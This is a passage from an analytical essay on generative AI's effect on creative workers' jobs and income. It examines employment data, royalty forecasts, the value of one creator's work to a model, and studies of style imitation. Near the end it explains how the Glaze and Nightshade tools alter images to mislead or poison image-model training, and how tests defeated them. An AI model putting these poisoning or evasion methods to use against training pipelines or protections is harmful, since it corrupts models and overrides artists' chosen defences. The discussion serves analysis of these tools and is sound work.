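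Politano regards that contrast as perhaps the clearest evidence of AI's influence, since every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment grows. But studio mergers, production moving abroad and audiences switching to creators on social media, which he also names, harm recorded media but not live events. For example, a studio can film a series abroad, but a theatre in Chicago can't perform for its local audience from another country. Live entertainment may also still have been recovering from the pandemic in August 2022, which would exaggerate its later growth.

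AI doesn't explain the timing of job losses in film very well either. Gioino reports that employment in film and television production peaked in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and has since fallen by more than a third. Streaming companies had been making shows at a loss to attract subscribers. They then cut production budgets, and the 2023 strikes followed. In Los Angeles, shooting days fell from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025. Video generators can't explain the early part of this decline, because in late 2024 they still couldn't make complete productions of good quality.

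Print had been losing jobs for decades before chatbots. Politano finds the recent losses in graphic design, live broadcasting and streaming harder to attribute to long-term decline, because employment there had been fairly steady. He also notes that media companies have reasons to keep quiet about using AI, because it could anger the public and weaken their claim to copyright. So the lack of announcements about AI replacing staff isn't good evidence that no staff have been replaced.

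Total losses have run at about 50,000 a year throughout, with some acceleration in recent months. If AI had been the main cause from the start, losses would probably have grown much faster as the models improved. But AI may have taken over from older causes as they faded, and the yearly totals would look much the same if this were a steady decline unrelated to AI.

Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026) found in *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* that employment in film and sound, publishing, and broadcasting fell by an average of 6.0% between the last quarters of 2022 and 2024, while it rose by 3.9% in all other industries. The two groups had followed similar trends before, and the difference-in-differences estimate of the gap is about ten percentage points. However, the strikes and the cuts in streaming budgets affected the same industries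 in those years, and Palmedo and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap.

### Who the statistics count

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once it is clear which people each source includes.

| Person | Payroll jobs in creative industries (Politano) | Employers' survey of artistic occupations (Makridis) | Household survey of artistic occupations (Makridis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant at a film studio | Counted | Left out | Left out |
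| Art director at a bank | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Self-employed illustrator | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Illustrator who works longer hours in a café | Left out | Left out | Left out |

The industry totals include people who do no creative work. The film category, for example, covers cinemas, so it counts ticket sellers as well as editors. The totals also leave out almost everyone in the British and American earnings surveys, because authors and illustrators rarely have an employer. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reports that Politano also found a steep fall in "independent artist" employment. In payroll data, that category covers only artists whose businesses have someone on a payroll, which excludes most freelancers.

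The household survey covers freelancers, but it records each person's occupation as the job in which they work the most hours. An illustrator who loses most of her commissions and takes a café job with longer hours is counted as a café worker. If she earned less than the average illustrator, her leaving raises the average for those who remain. Average earnings can therefore look stable while people leave the occupation.

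Official categories are also too broad to show what is happening to illustrators, whom US statistics group with painters and sculptors. "Writers and authors" likewise covers both advertising copywriters and novelists. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* criticises earlier research for similarly treating artists as one general category. The visual artists it surveyed reported overwhelmingly negative effects from generative AI, including fewer job opportunities, but the survey, like the trade surveys, had no comparison group.

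### Growing occupations in shrinking industries

In California, employment fell in the creative industries but grew in some creative occupations. *Creative Disruption* (2026), a report from Otis College of Art and Design in Los Angeles, found that the state's creative economy lost about 114,000 jobs, or about 14%, between late 2022 and 2025. Over the same period, employment in the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI grew faster than statewide employment. Writers and artists gained jobs, while actors and dancers lost them.

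Otis College concluded that AI isn't responsible for California's creative job losses. It relied mainly on a shift-share analysis, which estimates how many jobs the state would have lost if its creative industries had followed national trends. The actual loss was 57,000 jobs larger, so about half of the total was specific to California. Those extra losses weren't larger in industries more exposed to AI. High living and business costs and the end of the streaming boom seemed better explanations.

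That check covers only half of the missing jobs. If AI had cut advertising employment by the same percentage in every state, for example, the whole loss would fall in the other half, which followed national trends. The growth of exposed occupations is better evidence against a large AI effect. But the most exposed quarter includes software developers, who could be numerous enough to hide losses in smaller occupations, and growth since 2022 doesn't show how fast exposed occupations would have grown without AI.

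The college also interviewed more than 20 creative professionals, and none said AI had replaced a whole role. They used it for tasks with a clear right answer, such as erasing a stunt performer's wires from a shot. They were all still working in the field, so people whose jobs had disappeared might have answered differently.

### Jobs that employers never fill

An employer who needs fewer junior designers can stop advertising for them. Nobody loses a job and the pay of existing staff doesn't change, so the lost openings don't show up in redundancies or average wages.

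Research on the wider labour market suggests that AI is reducing employment among junior workers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) summarises another study, in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by around 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025. Employment of older workers in those occupations rose, and wages changed little. The same pattern among artists would be roughly consistent with Makridis's finding of steady pay and some weakness in employment.

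Neither result is specific to creative work, and Chandar, whom the first review also covers, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the government's monthly household survey. Exposed occupations may also be more sensitive to interest rates and the economy, so hiring in them could fall for reasons other than AI. Palmedo and colleagues studied creative industries directly and found that more job advertisements asking for AI skills were associated with lower employment among workers aged 22 to 24. The relationship grew stronger after 2022, but a correlation with advertisements is weak evidence that AI replaced workers.

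Evidence on Europe is thinner. *La Bohème?*, by Laliotis and Makridis, used the EU's Labour Force Survey for 2009 to 2023 and found that artists ranked about 0.46 wage deciles, or roughly five percentiles, below other salaried workers after allowing for demographic differences. This gap is an average over 15 years, and the data stop a year after ChatGPT's release, so it reflects a long-standing disadvantage and does not measure AI's effect.

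### The forecast of a 21% to 24% loss

The most widely quoted figures on creators' income are forecasts. In December 2024 CISAC, the international confederation of authors' and composers' societies, announced that generative AI would put 24% of music creators' revenues and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenues at risk by 2028 (press release, *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI*). CISAC paid the consultancy PMP Strategy for the research.

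For music, PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) first projected what collecting societies, which gather royalties for songwriters and composers, would take in during 2028 without generative AI. It then assumed that AI music would replace part of each kind of income, including 30% of digital royalties and 22% of those from television and radio. The result is a projected loss of €4 billion in 2028, out of about €16 billion.

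These replacement rates came from interviews and workshops with collecting societies and industry experts, not from sales data. PMP Strategy calls its view independent, but it checked its assumptions with CISAC and the societies, which would benefit politically from a large figure. CISAC says it commissioned the research to show how much value copyright works bring to AI companies, and it uses the results to call for new rules.

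The 24% loss forecast for music creators is relative to what they would earn without AI, not to what they earn now. In streaming, they received 8.2% of a €36 billion market in 2023, or about €3.0 billion. The study projects that their share will fall to 6.4% by 2028, but of a €57 billion market, which is about €3.6 billion. Their streaming income would therefore rise by nearly a quarter before inflation, but it would be €0.9 billion less than the roughly €4.5 billion they would have received without AI.

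The study also assumes that about €10 billion of the €11.4 billion spent on AI music in streaming would otherwise have gone to human-made music. In the stock library that Goldberg studied, only about a quarter of AI image sales replaced sales of human-made images. A higher rate is reasonable for streaming, because subscribers pay a flat monthly fee and AI songs mostly compete for a share of it. But the forecast depends heavily on this assumption.

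For film and television, PMP Strategy also counted payments that writers and other creators receive directly from producers, and income from dubbing and subtitling. It projects a €4.5 billion loss for 2028, partly because it expects producers to cut budgets as AI makes tasks such as screenwriting and translation cheaper. Neither percentage covers novelists, journalists or illustrators.

Both percentages compare a future with generative AI to one without it, so they can't show whether creators would gain by licensing their work or keeping it out of training.

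In February 2026 the same two percentages appeared in a cultural policy report by UNESCO, the UN's culture agency. Creatives Unite's *AI set to slash creators’ revenues by up to 24% by 2028* describes them as economic projections that UNESCO cites. They almost certainly come from the CISAC study, since the groups, percentages and year all match. The UN News headline *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026) presents the forecast as UNESCO's own finding and extends it to artists in general. A reader who sees both the CISAC study and the UNESCO report could easily mistake their figures for separate estimates.

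## How much one creator's work adds to a model

The income an illustrator would recover by keeping drawings out of training depends on the drawings' marginal contribution (how much worse the model would be without them) and on how many customers would return because of that difference.

The argument against withholding is that a generator would draw almost exactly as well without one illustrator's pictures, so customers who have switched to it would stay. The illustrator would bear all the disadvantages of withholding and gain almost nothing.

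### Less than half a penny

The gain from withholding has four parts:

gain = (quality the model loses × income regained per unit of quality lost) + fee − lost visibility − cost of protection

The fee is what a company pays because the creator refused to let it train for free. Lost visibility is income the creator loses because fewer people come across the work, for example when the creator posts less. The cost of protection includes the time spent opting out or cloaking images.

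Suppose an illustrator has 1,000 images in a training collection and loses £10,000 a year to AI. Two early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained on 2.3 billion pictures with English captions, according to Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* If the illustrator's share of the harm equals their share of that collection, withholding regains

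£10,000 × 1,000 ÷ 2,300,000,000 = £0.0043 a year,

which is less than half a penny. An illustrator who values time at £15 an hour would lose money by spending much more than a second a year on protection. The earlier example of ten illustrators assumed that leaving out one person's drawings would weaken the AI pictures by 0.1%, which is 2,300 times the proportional figure.

The choice of collection makes little practical difference. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) report in *Opt-In Art* that another version of Stable Diffusion was trained on 600 million pictures and estimate that more than 191 million of them contain artwork.

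| What the 1,000 images are a share of | Number of pictures | Income regained per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with captions in any language (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | 5.85 billion | 0.2p |
| Pictures with English captions (versions 1.1 and 1.5) | 2.3 billion | 0.4p |
| Smaller collection (version 1.4) | 600 million | 1.7p |
| Artworks in the smaller collection | 191 million | 5.2p |

Even if the generator learned nothing about drawing from the photographs, so that only the artworks counted, the illustrator would regain about 5p. A £5 licence fee is more than the half-penny would add up to in a thousand years. For a typical illustrator, the result therefore depends almost entirely on the licence fee, the lost visibility and the cost of protection.

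The calculation also assumes that the illustrator regains income in proportion to the drop in the generator's quality, so a generator 1% worse would return 1% of the lost income. The real return could be smaller if customers who want a party drawing don't notice a slightly worse balloon, or if they switch to another generator that did train on the images. It could be larger if many customers find the generator only just good enough. But to regain even £100 a year, the illustrator's images would have to matter 23,000 times as much as the average image in the collection.

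### Common images and rare ones

The true figure is probably lower for most illustrators, because each extra picture adds less to a large collection than to a small one. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*. They trained simple models many times with and without a particular item, such as one film review, and recorded the difference in error. On average, an item's contribution followed the formula

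contribution ≈ c / k^α

where k is the number of other items in the training data, and c and α differ from item to item. Most values of α lay between 1 and 1.5. When the data grow tenfold, an item with an α of 1 contributes a tenth as much as before, and one with an α of 1.5 about a thirtieth.

The half-penny corresponds to an α of 1. If α were 1.1, a picture that contributed exactly its equal share in a collection of 1,000 would contribute only about a quarter of its equal share in a collection of 2.3 billion, and the illustrator would regain a tenth of a penny. Covert and colleagues tested the formula on small datasets, with only 100 to 1,000 items in the film-review experiment. Applying it to billions of pictures is a long extrapolation, so it is a better guide to the direction of the error in the half-penny figure than to the size of that error.

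Unusual work can count for much more. Verma and colleagues estimated that Stable Diffusion starts to imitate an artist's style recognisably once its training data contain between 200 and 600 images in that style. When a customer types an illustrator's name into the generator, those few hundred images matter far more than the billions of others. If such customers accounted for £500 of the £10,000 loss, withholding enough images to fall below the threshold might regain most of that sum, about 100,000 times the proportional figure.

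That estimate comes from comparing artists who had many images in the data with artists who had few, not from adding or removing one artist's images. It is also less useful to famous artists than it sounds. The collection held about 213,000 images for Van Gogh, and a living artist with a similar following couldn't withhold the copies that fans, galleries and newspapers had posted. Few customers know the names of most illustrators. Copying one person's style is therefore the main exception to the half-penny calculation, but it accounts for much of the loss only when customers want that person's work.

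### Language models without the blocked pages

Nobody has retrained a large commercial model to see what one illustrator's pictures contributed. Researchers have instead trained smaller models on data with far more than one person's work removed. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) started from a large collection of educational web pages and made a second version, 8% smaller, without any site whose robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. They then trained a small language model on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from each version.

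On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the blocked pages averaged 42.8%, and the model trained with them averaged 42.5%. The lead comes from a single test. On the other nine, the model trained without the pages averaged 41.1% and the other averaged 41.4%. Either difference could easily be noise.

Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had blocked crawlers, and trained a third model, which averaged 42.6%. Part of the explanation is that news spreads beyond the site that published it. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times page. Removing the blocked sites lowered the share to 0.267%, and many of the remaining matches were republished articles. A journalist whose newspaper blocks every crawler may therefore have little control over whether a model learns from their articles.

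Medicine was an exception. When Fan and colleagues put blocked medical pages back into the last stage of a longer training run, scores rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on biomedical research questions and from 44.5% to 46.9% on health and science claims. A few large publishers had supplied much of this material, and other websites were apparently a poor substitute.

Blocking also had a small effect on copying and factual recall. The model trained without the blocked pages copied passages about 8% shorter from New York Times articles, and it answered 27.5% of factual questions about those articles correctly, compared with 28.9% for the model trained with the pages.

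These models are tiny by commercial standards, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap would grow with size. The tests also leave out what matters most to a writer's income, which is whether readers would buy a model's novels or a client would accept its advertising copy. They measure only whether a model knows facts and can reason about everyday situations, so a model could lose nothing on them and still write duller stories.

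### A model that learned from photographs

Ren and colleagues came closer to testing what customers buy. They trained an image model on almost no art, then checked whether it could learn a painter's style from a few examples. The training set was 9.1 million photographs, with pictures of artworks filtered out. In a hand check of 10,000 images, 315 contained some art before filtering and about 70 did afterwards. None of the remaining images with art showed a painting, and most showed sculptures, logos or installations.

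They then fine-tuned the model separately for each of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings per artist and about 22 on average. In an online study, 42 people looked at three paintings by an artist and chose which of two generated pictures matched the style better. The results depended on the competitor:

- Against Stable Diffusion prompted with just the artist's name, people preferred the photograph-trained model 76% of the time.
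- When Stable Diffusion had the same fine-tuning, the two did about equally well.
- Against Stable Diffusion combined with a stronger technique for copying a style from reference pictures, people chose the photograph-trained model only 31.5% of the time.

Training on art in general still helped a model when someone used the best technique, but most of the model's ability to imitate a painter came from a couple of dozen paintings that a user could supply after training. Ren and colleagues conclude that restricting training data may not be enough to protect artists' styles. An illustrator who kept all 1,000 images out of a company's training data would have little protection against a customer who saved 20 of them from a portfolio page.

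The experiment is limited evidence about working illustrators. The artists were established painters such as Picasso and Matisse, and the comparison model dates from 2022. The model was also weaker than Stable Diffusion at depicting scenes in general, which may reflect its much smaller training set. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that an image generator needs any particular living artist's work in its training data to make art.

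*Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (Abrahamsen and Yao, 2023) describes a program that developed painting styles from the researchers' own photographs, without any artworks as examples. The program painted each photograph with simulated brush strokes, and a second network had to work out the original photograph from the painting. This pushed the program towards simplified but recognisable pictures. Abrahamsen and Yao don't claim that the results compete with human artists.

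### Models built from permitted material

Some developers have trained models only on material that its owners have released or have not blocked. If such models compete well, a company could replace the work that creators withhold, and those creators would regain little income even by acting together.

CommonCanvas, an image model that Ren and colleagues used for comparison, was trained on about 30 million pictures under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse on stated conditions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on 20 times as many. In a standard test on everyday scenes, CommonCanvas's images resembled real pictures more closely than Stable Diffusion's did, and matched their captions about equally well. That test is weak evidence about drawings.

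In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, government documents, computer code and books whose copyright has expired. Their Comma language models, trained on this collection, matched Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size that were trained with similar amounts of computing power. The first Comma model beat the models it was compared with on more than half the tests and was especially good at code.

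Comma was weaker on tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest the collection contains too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies, which are mostly under ordinary copyright. This is some evidence that unpaid writing by ordinary people adds something that official documents don't. Comma also trailed Alibaba's Qwen3 8B by a wide margin, but Qwen3 had trained on at least 18 times as much text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from licensing.

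A Swiss project tried a less strict rule at a larger scale. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text. The project applied websites' January 2025 opt-outs to pages crawled as far back as 2013, which removed about 8% of its English text and 4% of its text in other languages. The table gives average scores on two groups of tests, before any chatbot training.

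| Model | Language and everyday reasoning | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4% | 58.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8% | 72.5% |

The small Apertus model was competitive, but the large one was well behind on facts. The chatbot versions of both were also much weaker at maths and coding than similar-sized models. Opt-outs are unlikely to explain most of this, because the Swiss team devoted about 40% of the training text to languages other than English and skipped a later kind of training that improves maths and coding in other models.

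All of these models are far behind the leading commercial systems of late 2026, but a model doesn't have to be the best to replace people's work. The chatbot that replaced freelance writers on property descriptions and "About us" pages in early 2023 was also weak by current standards, so a model built only from permitted text could probably replace some of the same commissions.

### What whole categories add

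Meta has argued, in its defence against authors' copyright claims, that a single work adds little to a model. An expert witness for the company said that one book changed a model's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06%, which was no more than noise. If each book added 0.06% and these effects simply added up, about 1,700 books would account for everything the model could do, so the average book must add far less.

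Nick Vincent wrote on the blog nickmvincent in April 2025 that the figure matters only if every author acts alone. If everyone who had ever written anything withheld their work together, they could claim credit for the model's entire performance. Vincent thinks both cases are unrealistic and wants researchers to measure how much the work of industries, companies and interest groups adds to a model instead.

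A single book can be worth almost nothing to a company that badly wants a million of them. Meta's staff seem to have valued books highly as a category. The court order in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (US District Court for the Northern District of California) starts from the premise that a model's performance depends on the amount and quality of its training data. According to the Authors Guild, the court called books "especially valuable training data", and one Meta employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books".

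*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct measurement of how much whole categories of work add to a model. It compares models trained with and without copyrighted books and newspapers. The training data came from the National Library of Norway, which has digitised almost every book in Norwegian, and was used with the consent of rights holders. The Norwegian government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors.

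| Copyrighted material added | Change in average score on 28 Norwegian tasks |
|---|---|
| Books and newspapers, with the same amount of training | +6.7% |
| Newspapers, in extra training | +6.4% |
| Non-fiction books, in extra training | +3.2% |
| Fiction books, in extra training | −1.4% |

The last three models had about 16% more training than the model they were compared with, so some of the gain attributed to newspapers and non-fiction may come from the extra training. Divided equally among the 360,000 non-fiction books, the 3.2% comes to about 0.000009% each.

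On this evidence, Norway's novelists could all have withheld their books without lowering the model's score. But the score came from tasks such as translation, summarising and answering questions, and none tested storytelling. Adding fiction did make the model's writing more varied, which is closer to what a novelist sells. The researchers call for new tests of creative writing.

The benefit of copyrighted material also shrank when training began from an existing model that had already been trained on a lot of text, mainly in English. The versions with and without the books and newspapers scored nearly the same. Either the extra text added less to a model already trained on so much, or the existing model had already learned from similar books. Both explanations would apply even more strongly to today's commercial models.

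### The free-rider problem

Even if withholding worked well for a whole profession, each member would have a reason to leave it to the others. Suppose 100,000 illustrators each lose £10,000 a year to an image generator. If they all withheld their work, the generator would get enough worse that each would regain £1,000 a year. Protection costs each of them £50 a year, so each would gain £950 overall.

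If the benefit grows evenly with the number who take part, one illustrator's refusal adds £1,000 to the profession's income. That is shared among 100,000 people, so the illustrator who refused gets a penny. An illustrator who doesn't withhold while the others do still regains £999.99 and saves the £50. Everyone faces the same choice, so few people withhold and nobody regains much. Economists call this the free-rider problem. A town can't easily fund a flood wall through voluntary donations for the same reason, since the wall also protects people who gave nothing.

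In practice, the benefit of withholding work probably wouldn't grow evenly as more people joined, which makes the problem worse. In the standard formula that Covert and colleagues build on, the part of a model's error that more data could remove is proportional to 1/k^λ, where k is the amount of training data. If λ is 0.1, which matches the α of 1.1 used earlier, removing a random half of the data raises that part of the error by only 7%. Removing 90% raises it by 26%, and removing 99% raises it by 58%. A campaign that persuaded half the world's illustrators to withhold their work might therefore hardly change what customers see, even though those illustrators would have paid for protection in the meantime.

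Withholding work also gets harder to sustain as more creators do it. If most illustrators refused to sell, a company short of drawings would offer more money to the rest, and each illustrator who accepted would make the others' refusal less effective.

These figures assume that the people who withhold their work are a random mix of creators. A smaller group can have more influence if it controls most of a narrow kind of material that has no good substitute, as the medical publishers in the experiment by Fan and colleagues seem to have done. Illustrators rarely control that much of any kind of material, because thousands of others draw the same subjects. A union or collecting society could reduce free riding by having its members refuse or license together, but it would still need to represent people whose work a company can't easily replace.

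## Imitation of a named artist or author, and the tools meant to prevent it

Whether a generator learned from an illustrator's work can matter a great deal when a publisher wants a cover in that illustrator's style, but it doesn't matter to a customer who needs a picture of balloons. Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* describes Mignon Zakuga, who illustrates book covers and makes art for video games. Over a year, several potential clients dropped off her waiting list and used AI images instead, many of which resembled her dark painting style.

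People imitate an artist in two main ways. They can type the artist's name into a generator, which works if its training data included many of the artist's pictures labelled with that name. If the artist is less famous, someone can fine-tune a model on a few of the artist's pictures. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that this takes as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap home graphics card. In one early case, a Reddit user made a model that imitated the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave it away online.

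### Fifty authors, imitated by people and by AI

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the most detailed test of imitation in writing. The researchers chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, and recruited 28 expert writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Each expert received 20 sample passages by an author, a description of the author's style and a summary of a scene. The expert then wrote up to 450 words in that author's voice for $75, with no time limit.

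Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) did the same task from the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works and had it write one excerpt. They left the original scene out of the fine-tuning material so that the model could not repeat it.

Readers compared a human excerpt with an AI one without knowing which was which. The readers were 28 experts, who judged each other's work but never their own, and 516 college-educated general readers in the US and UK. For each pair, readers chose either the better-written excerpt or the one closer to the author's style. When judging style, they could also see the author's original passage.

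| Readers and question | Chose AI after prompting alone | Chose AI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Experts clearly preferred human writing when the AI had only instructions and writing samples, but they preferred the AI's writing after it was fine-tuned on the author's books. General readers already thought the prompted AI wrote better than the humans, and they favored the AI by a wider margin after fine-tuning.

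The paper reports these results as odds ratios, which make the differences look larger. It gives the experts' preference for fine-tuned AI on style as 8.16, which is the odds of choosing AI text (74 to 26) divided by the odds of choosing human text (26 to 74). Experts chose the AI excerpt a little less than three times as often as the human one, not eight times. The middle column of the table was calculated from the published odds ratios in the same way.

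Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect as AI-written. Pangram, the detector used in both studies of Amazon books, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, partly because prompted models used more clichés, which the experts marked down. Those studies could therefore have missed some AI text from self-publishers who fine-tune their models.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with the prompted models for each author. Fine-tuning typically improved results by 34 percentage points on style and 13 on quality, though quality did not improve for six of the 30 authors. This comparison comes closer than most income studies to showing what training on one person's work adds. It still isn't a clean test of keeping an author's work out of training, because the prompted models were given 20 samples of the author's prose and their general training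 may have included the author's books.

Models fine-tuned on a small amount of an author's work did about as well as those fine-tuned on a large amount. The fine-tuning sets ran from about 0.9 million to 11 million tokens, judging by the prices the researchers paid. An established novelist who managed to keep one recent book out of such a set would therefore gain little protection. The result doesn't cover a first-time author, whose single novel might come to 0.1 million tokens.

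### What an imitation costs

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The expert writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, so the model's raw text was 99.7% cheaper at the median.

However, Chakrabarty and colleagues left out the cost of turning raw text into a novel. If an editor spent 300 hours at $30 an hour choosing, joining and rewriting passages, the total would rise to about $9,100 and the saving would fall to 64%. That would still tempt a publisher, but most of the remaining cost would be the editor's pay.

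*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) is a follow-up with 28 expert judges and 131 general readers. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was only prompted, and AI writing in 62% of cases when it was fine-tuned. These figures are higher than the 73% and 58% that the first paper implies for writing quality, possibly because they count which excerpt won a majority of its three expert judges. If judges chose independently, individual preference rates of 73% and 58% would produce majority rates of about 82% and 62%.

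The follow-up has the same design as the first experiment and the data appear to overlap, so it adds little independent confirmation. It mostly adds interviews with 21 of the writers, many of whom lost confidence in their judgement when they learned that they had preferred AI-generated writing. General readers had justified their choices by flow and clarity, while experts wrote more about voice, imagery and characters' inner lives.

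### Why a preferred excerpt may not sell

The famous authors did not compete in the experiment. A reader judging quality compared an AI excerpt with one by a young writer paid $75 to imitate Atwood. GPT-4o imitated Atwood better than those writers did, but this does not show that people would rather read GPT-4o than Atwood. The results are more relevant to people who earn money by writing in someone else's voice, such as ghostwriters and authors hired to continue a series.

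Another limitation is that all the fine-tuning results depend on only 30 AI excerpts, one for each author, despite the 10,920 reader judgements. A model that wrote one good scene might have written a poor second one.

A 450-word passage can't show whether a novel's plot, pacing and characters hold up over hours of reading. *AI translation of literary texts is “fine”* (2026) used a much longer task, paying readers for about four hours' work on each book. They often preferred the human translation and commented on problems with phrasing, context and voice in the AI versions. Translating a book is different from imitating an author's style, but the study suggests that faults can build up over a longer read. By contrast, in a blind New York Times quiz that used short passages, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text.

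Buyers also know whose book they are buying. A seller can't lawfully put Atwood's name on an AI-written novel, and her fans buy her books largely because she wrote them. Participants in the experiment didn't know which text came from AI, so it can't show how many would have changed their minds if told. But some readers might accept an AI imitation at $1 in place of a $15 novel.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case over Meta's use of books, Judge Vince Chhabria speculated that AI books would take few sales from famous authors and more from newcomers. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that their results point to considerable competition for famous authors too, because a model can reproduce the distinctive voice that makes them valuable. Their experiment weakens the idea that a voice is hard to copy, but the judge's main point still holds, because established authors also have readers who look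 for their names.

None of the usual ways of keeping work out of training would have stopped the researchers, who bought the authors' ebooks and converted them to plain text. A novelist can't sell books and also keep them from a determined buyer, so any protection has to come from law or from the companies that offer fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on one author's works to imitate them should not count as fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. They think the case for fair use is stronger for a general-purpose model, which doesn't target any particular author.

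### How Glaze and Nightshade work

Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago released two free programs for visual artists that are meant to spoil imitations, Glaze in March 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024.

Glaze makes small changes to a picture that alter how an image model represents its style. The model's feature extractor turns each picture into a list of numbers that summarises its content and style, and pictures in similar styles get similar numbers. Glaze makes a copy of the picture in a style unlike the artist's own, then searches for changes to the original that move its numbers towards those of the copy, while keeping the visible difference below a set limit. A realistic charcoal portrait may look unchanged to a person but have numbers close to those of a Jackson Pollock. A model fine-tuned on enough of these portraits associates the artist's name with the wrong style.

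In the makers' tests, artists rated the protection successful for 93% of cloaked work, compared with 5% for uncloaked work. More than 92% of the artists said they would post pictures cloaked that strongly on their websites. When artists could cloak only a quarter of the pictures an imitator used, the success rating was still 87%. Most of the judges were recruited through artists' professional networks, and nearly all saw AI imitation as a threat, but they were also the people best able to judge whether an imitation had captured a style.

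*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool directed at companies that build general models. It alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong meaning for a word. A poisoned picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people, but the numbers a model computes from it resemble those for a cat, and a model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when customers ask for dogs. Earlier attacks of this kind typically had to poison nearly 20% of a training set. Nightshade can work with fewer than 100 pictures, because even a collection of billions contains relatively few pictures for any single word. The damage also spreads to related words, such as "puppy" and "wolf".

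Glaze may give some protection to an artist who uses it. Nightshade protects its user much less, because its main effect is to make scraping riskier for companies, which benefits every artist whether or not they use the tool. Nightshade therefore has the same free-rider problem as any other collective refusal.

Zhao told Leeson and Ryssdal that the collective purpose is to push companies towards paying for licences. According to *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), Nightshade's makers describe it as putting "a small incremental price" on each item a company takes without permission. Zhao said in the University of Chicago's *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy* that the aim was to give "a little bit of teeth to copyright".

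Suppose, using invented prices, that a company can check and clean pictures for a tenth of a cent each, while licences cost even $1 a picture. For a collection of 2.3 billion pictures, cleaning would cost $2.3 million and licences $2.3 billion. At prices like these, poisoning would have to make cleaning far more expensive, or unreliable, before licences became the cheaper option. A company could also discard the suspect pictures, which would give artists who object to training what they asked for, but no money.

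### Tests of the protection

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first widely noticed independent test, reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned an image model on 18 protected pictures and, separately, on the unprotected originals. Paid online workers then chose the better of the two imitations. They would choose the imitation made from protected pictures half the time if a tool did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

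With Glaze, people chose the imitation made from protected work 30% of the time, even though the researchers had not tried to get round the protection. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the makers' own results implied at most 10%. After the researchers applied simple, widely available techniques, the typical figure was above 40% for all three tools, and about the same for historical (42%) and contemporary (44%) artists. When an imitator could try several techniques and keep the best result, the protection made no noticeable difference for most artists.

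The Glaze team asked artists whether an imitation had succeeded, while the tool's critics asked ordinary people which of two imitations looked better. Most artists the critics approached declined to join a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools. A client commissioning a book cover is probably more like the ordinary viewers, so those viewers' answers are more relevant to income. The 30% result means Glaze still has some value against a careless imitator, though the amount varied a lot between artists.

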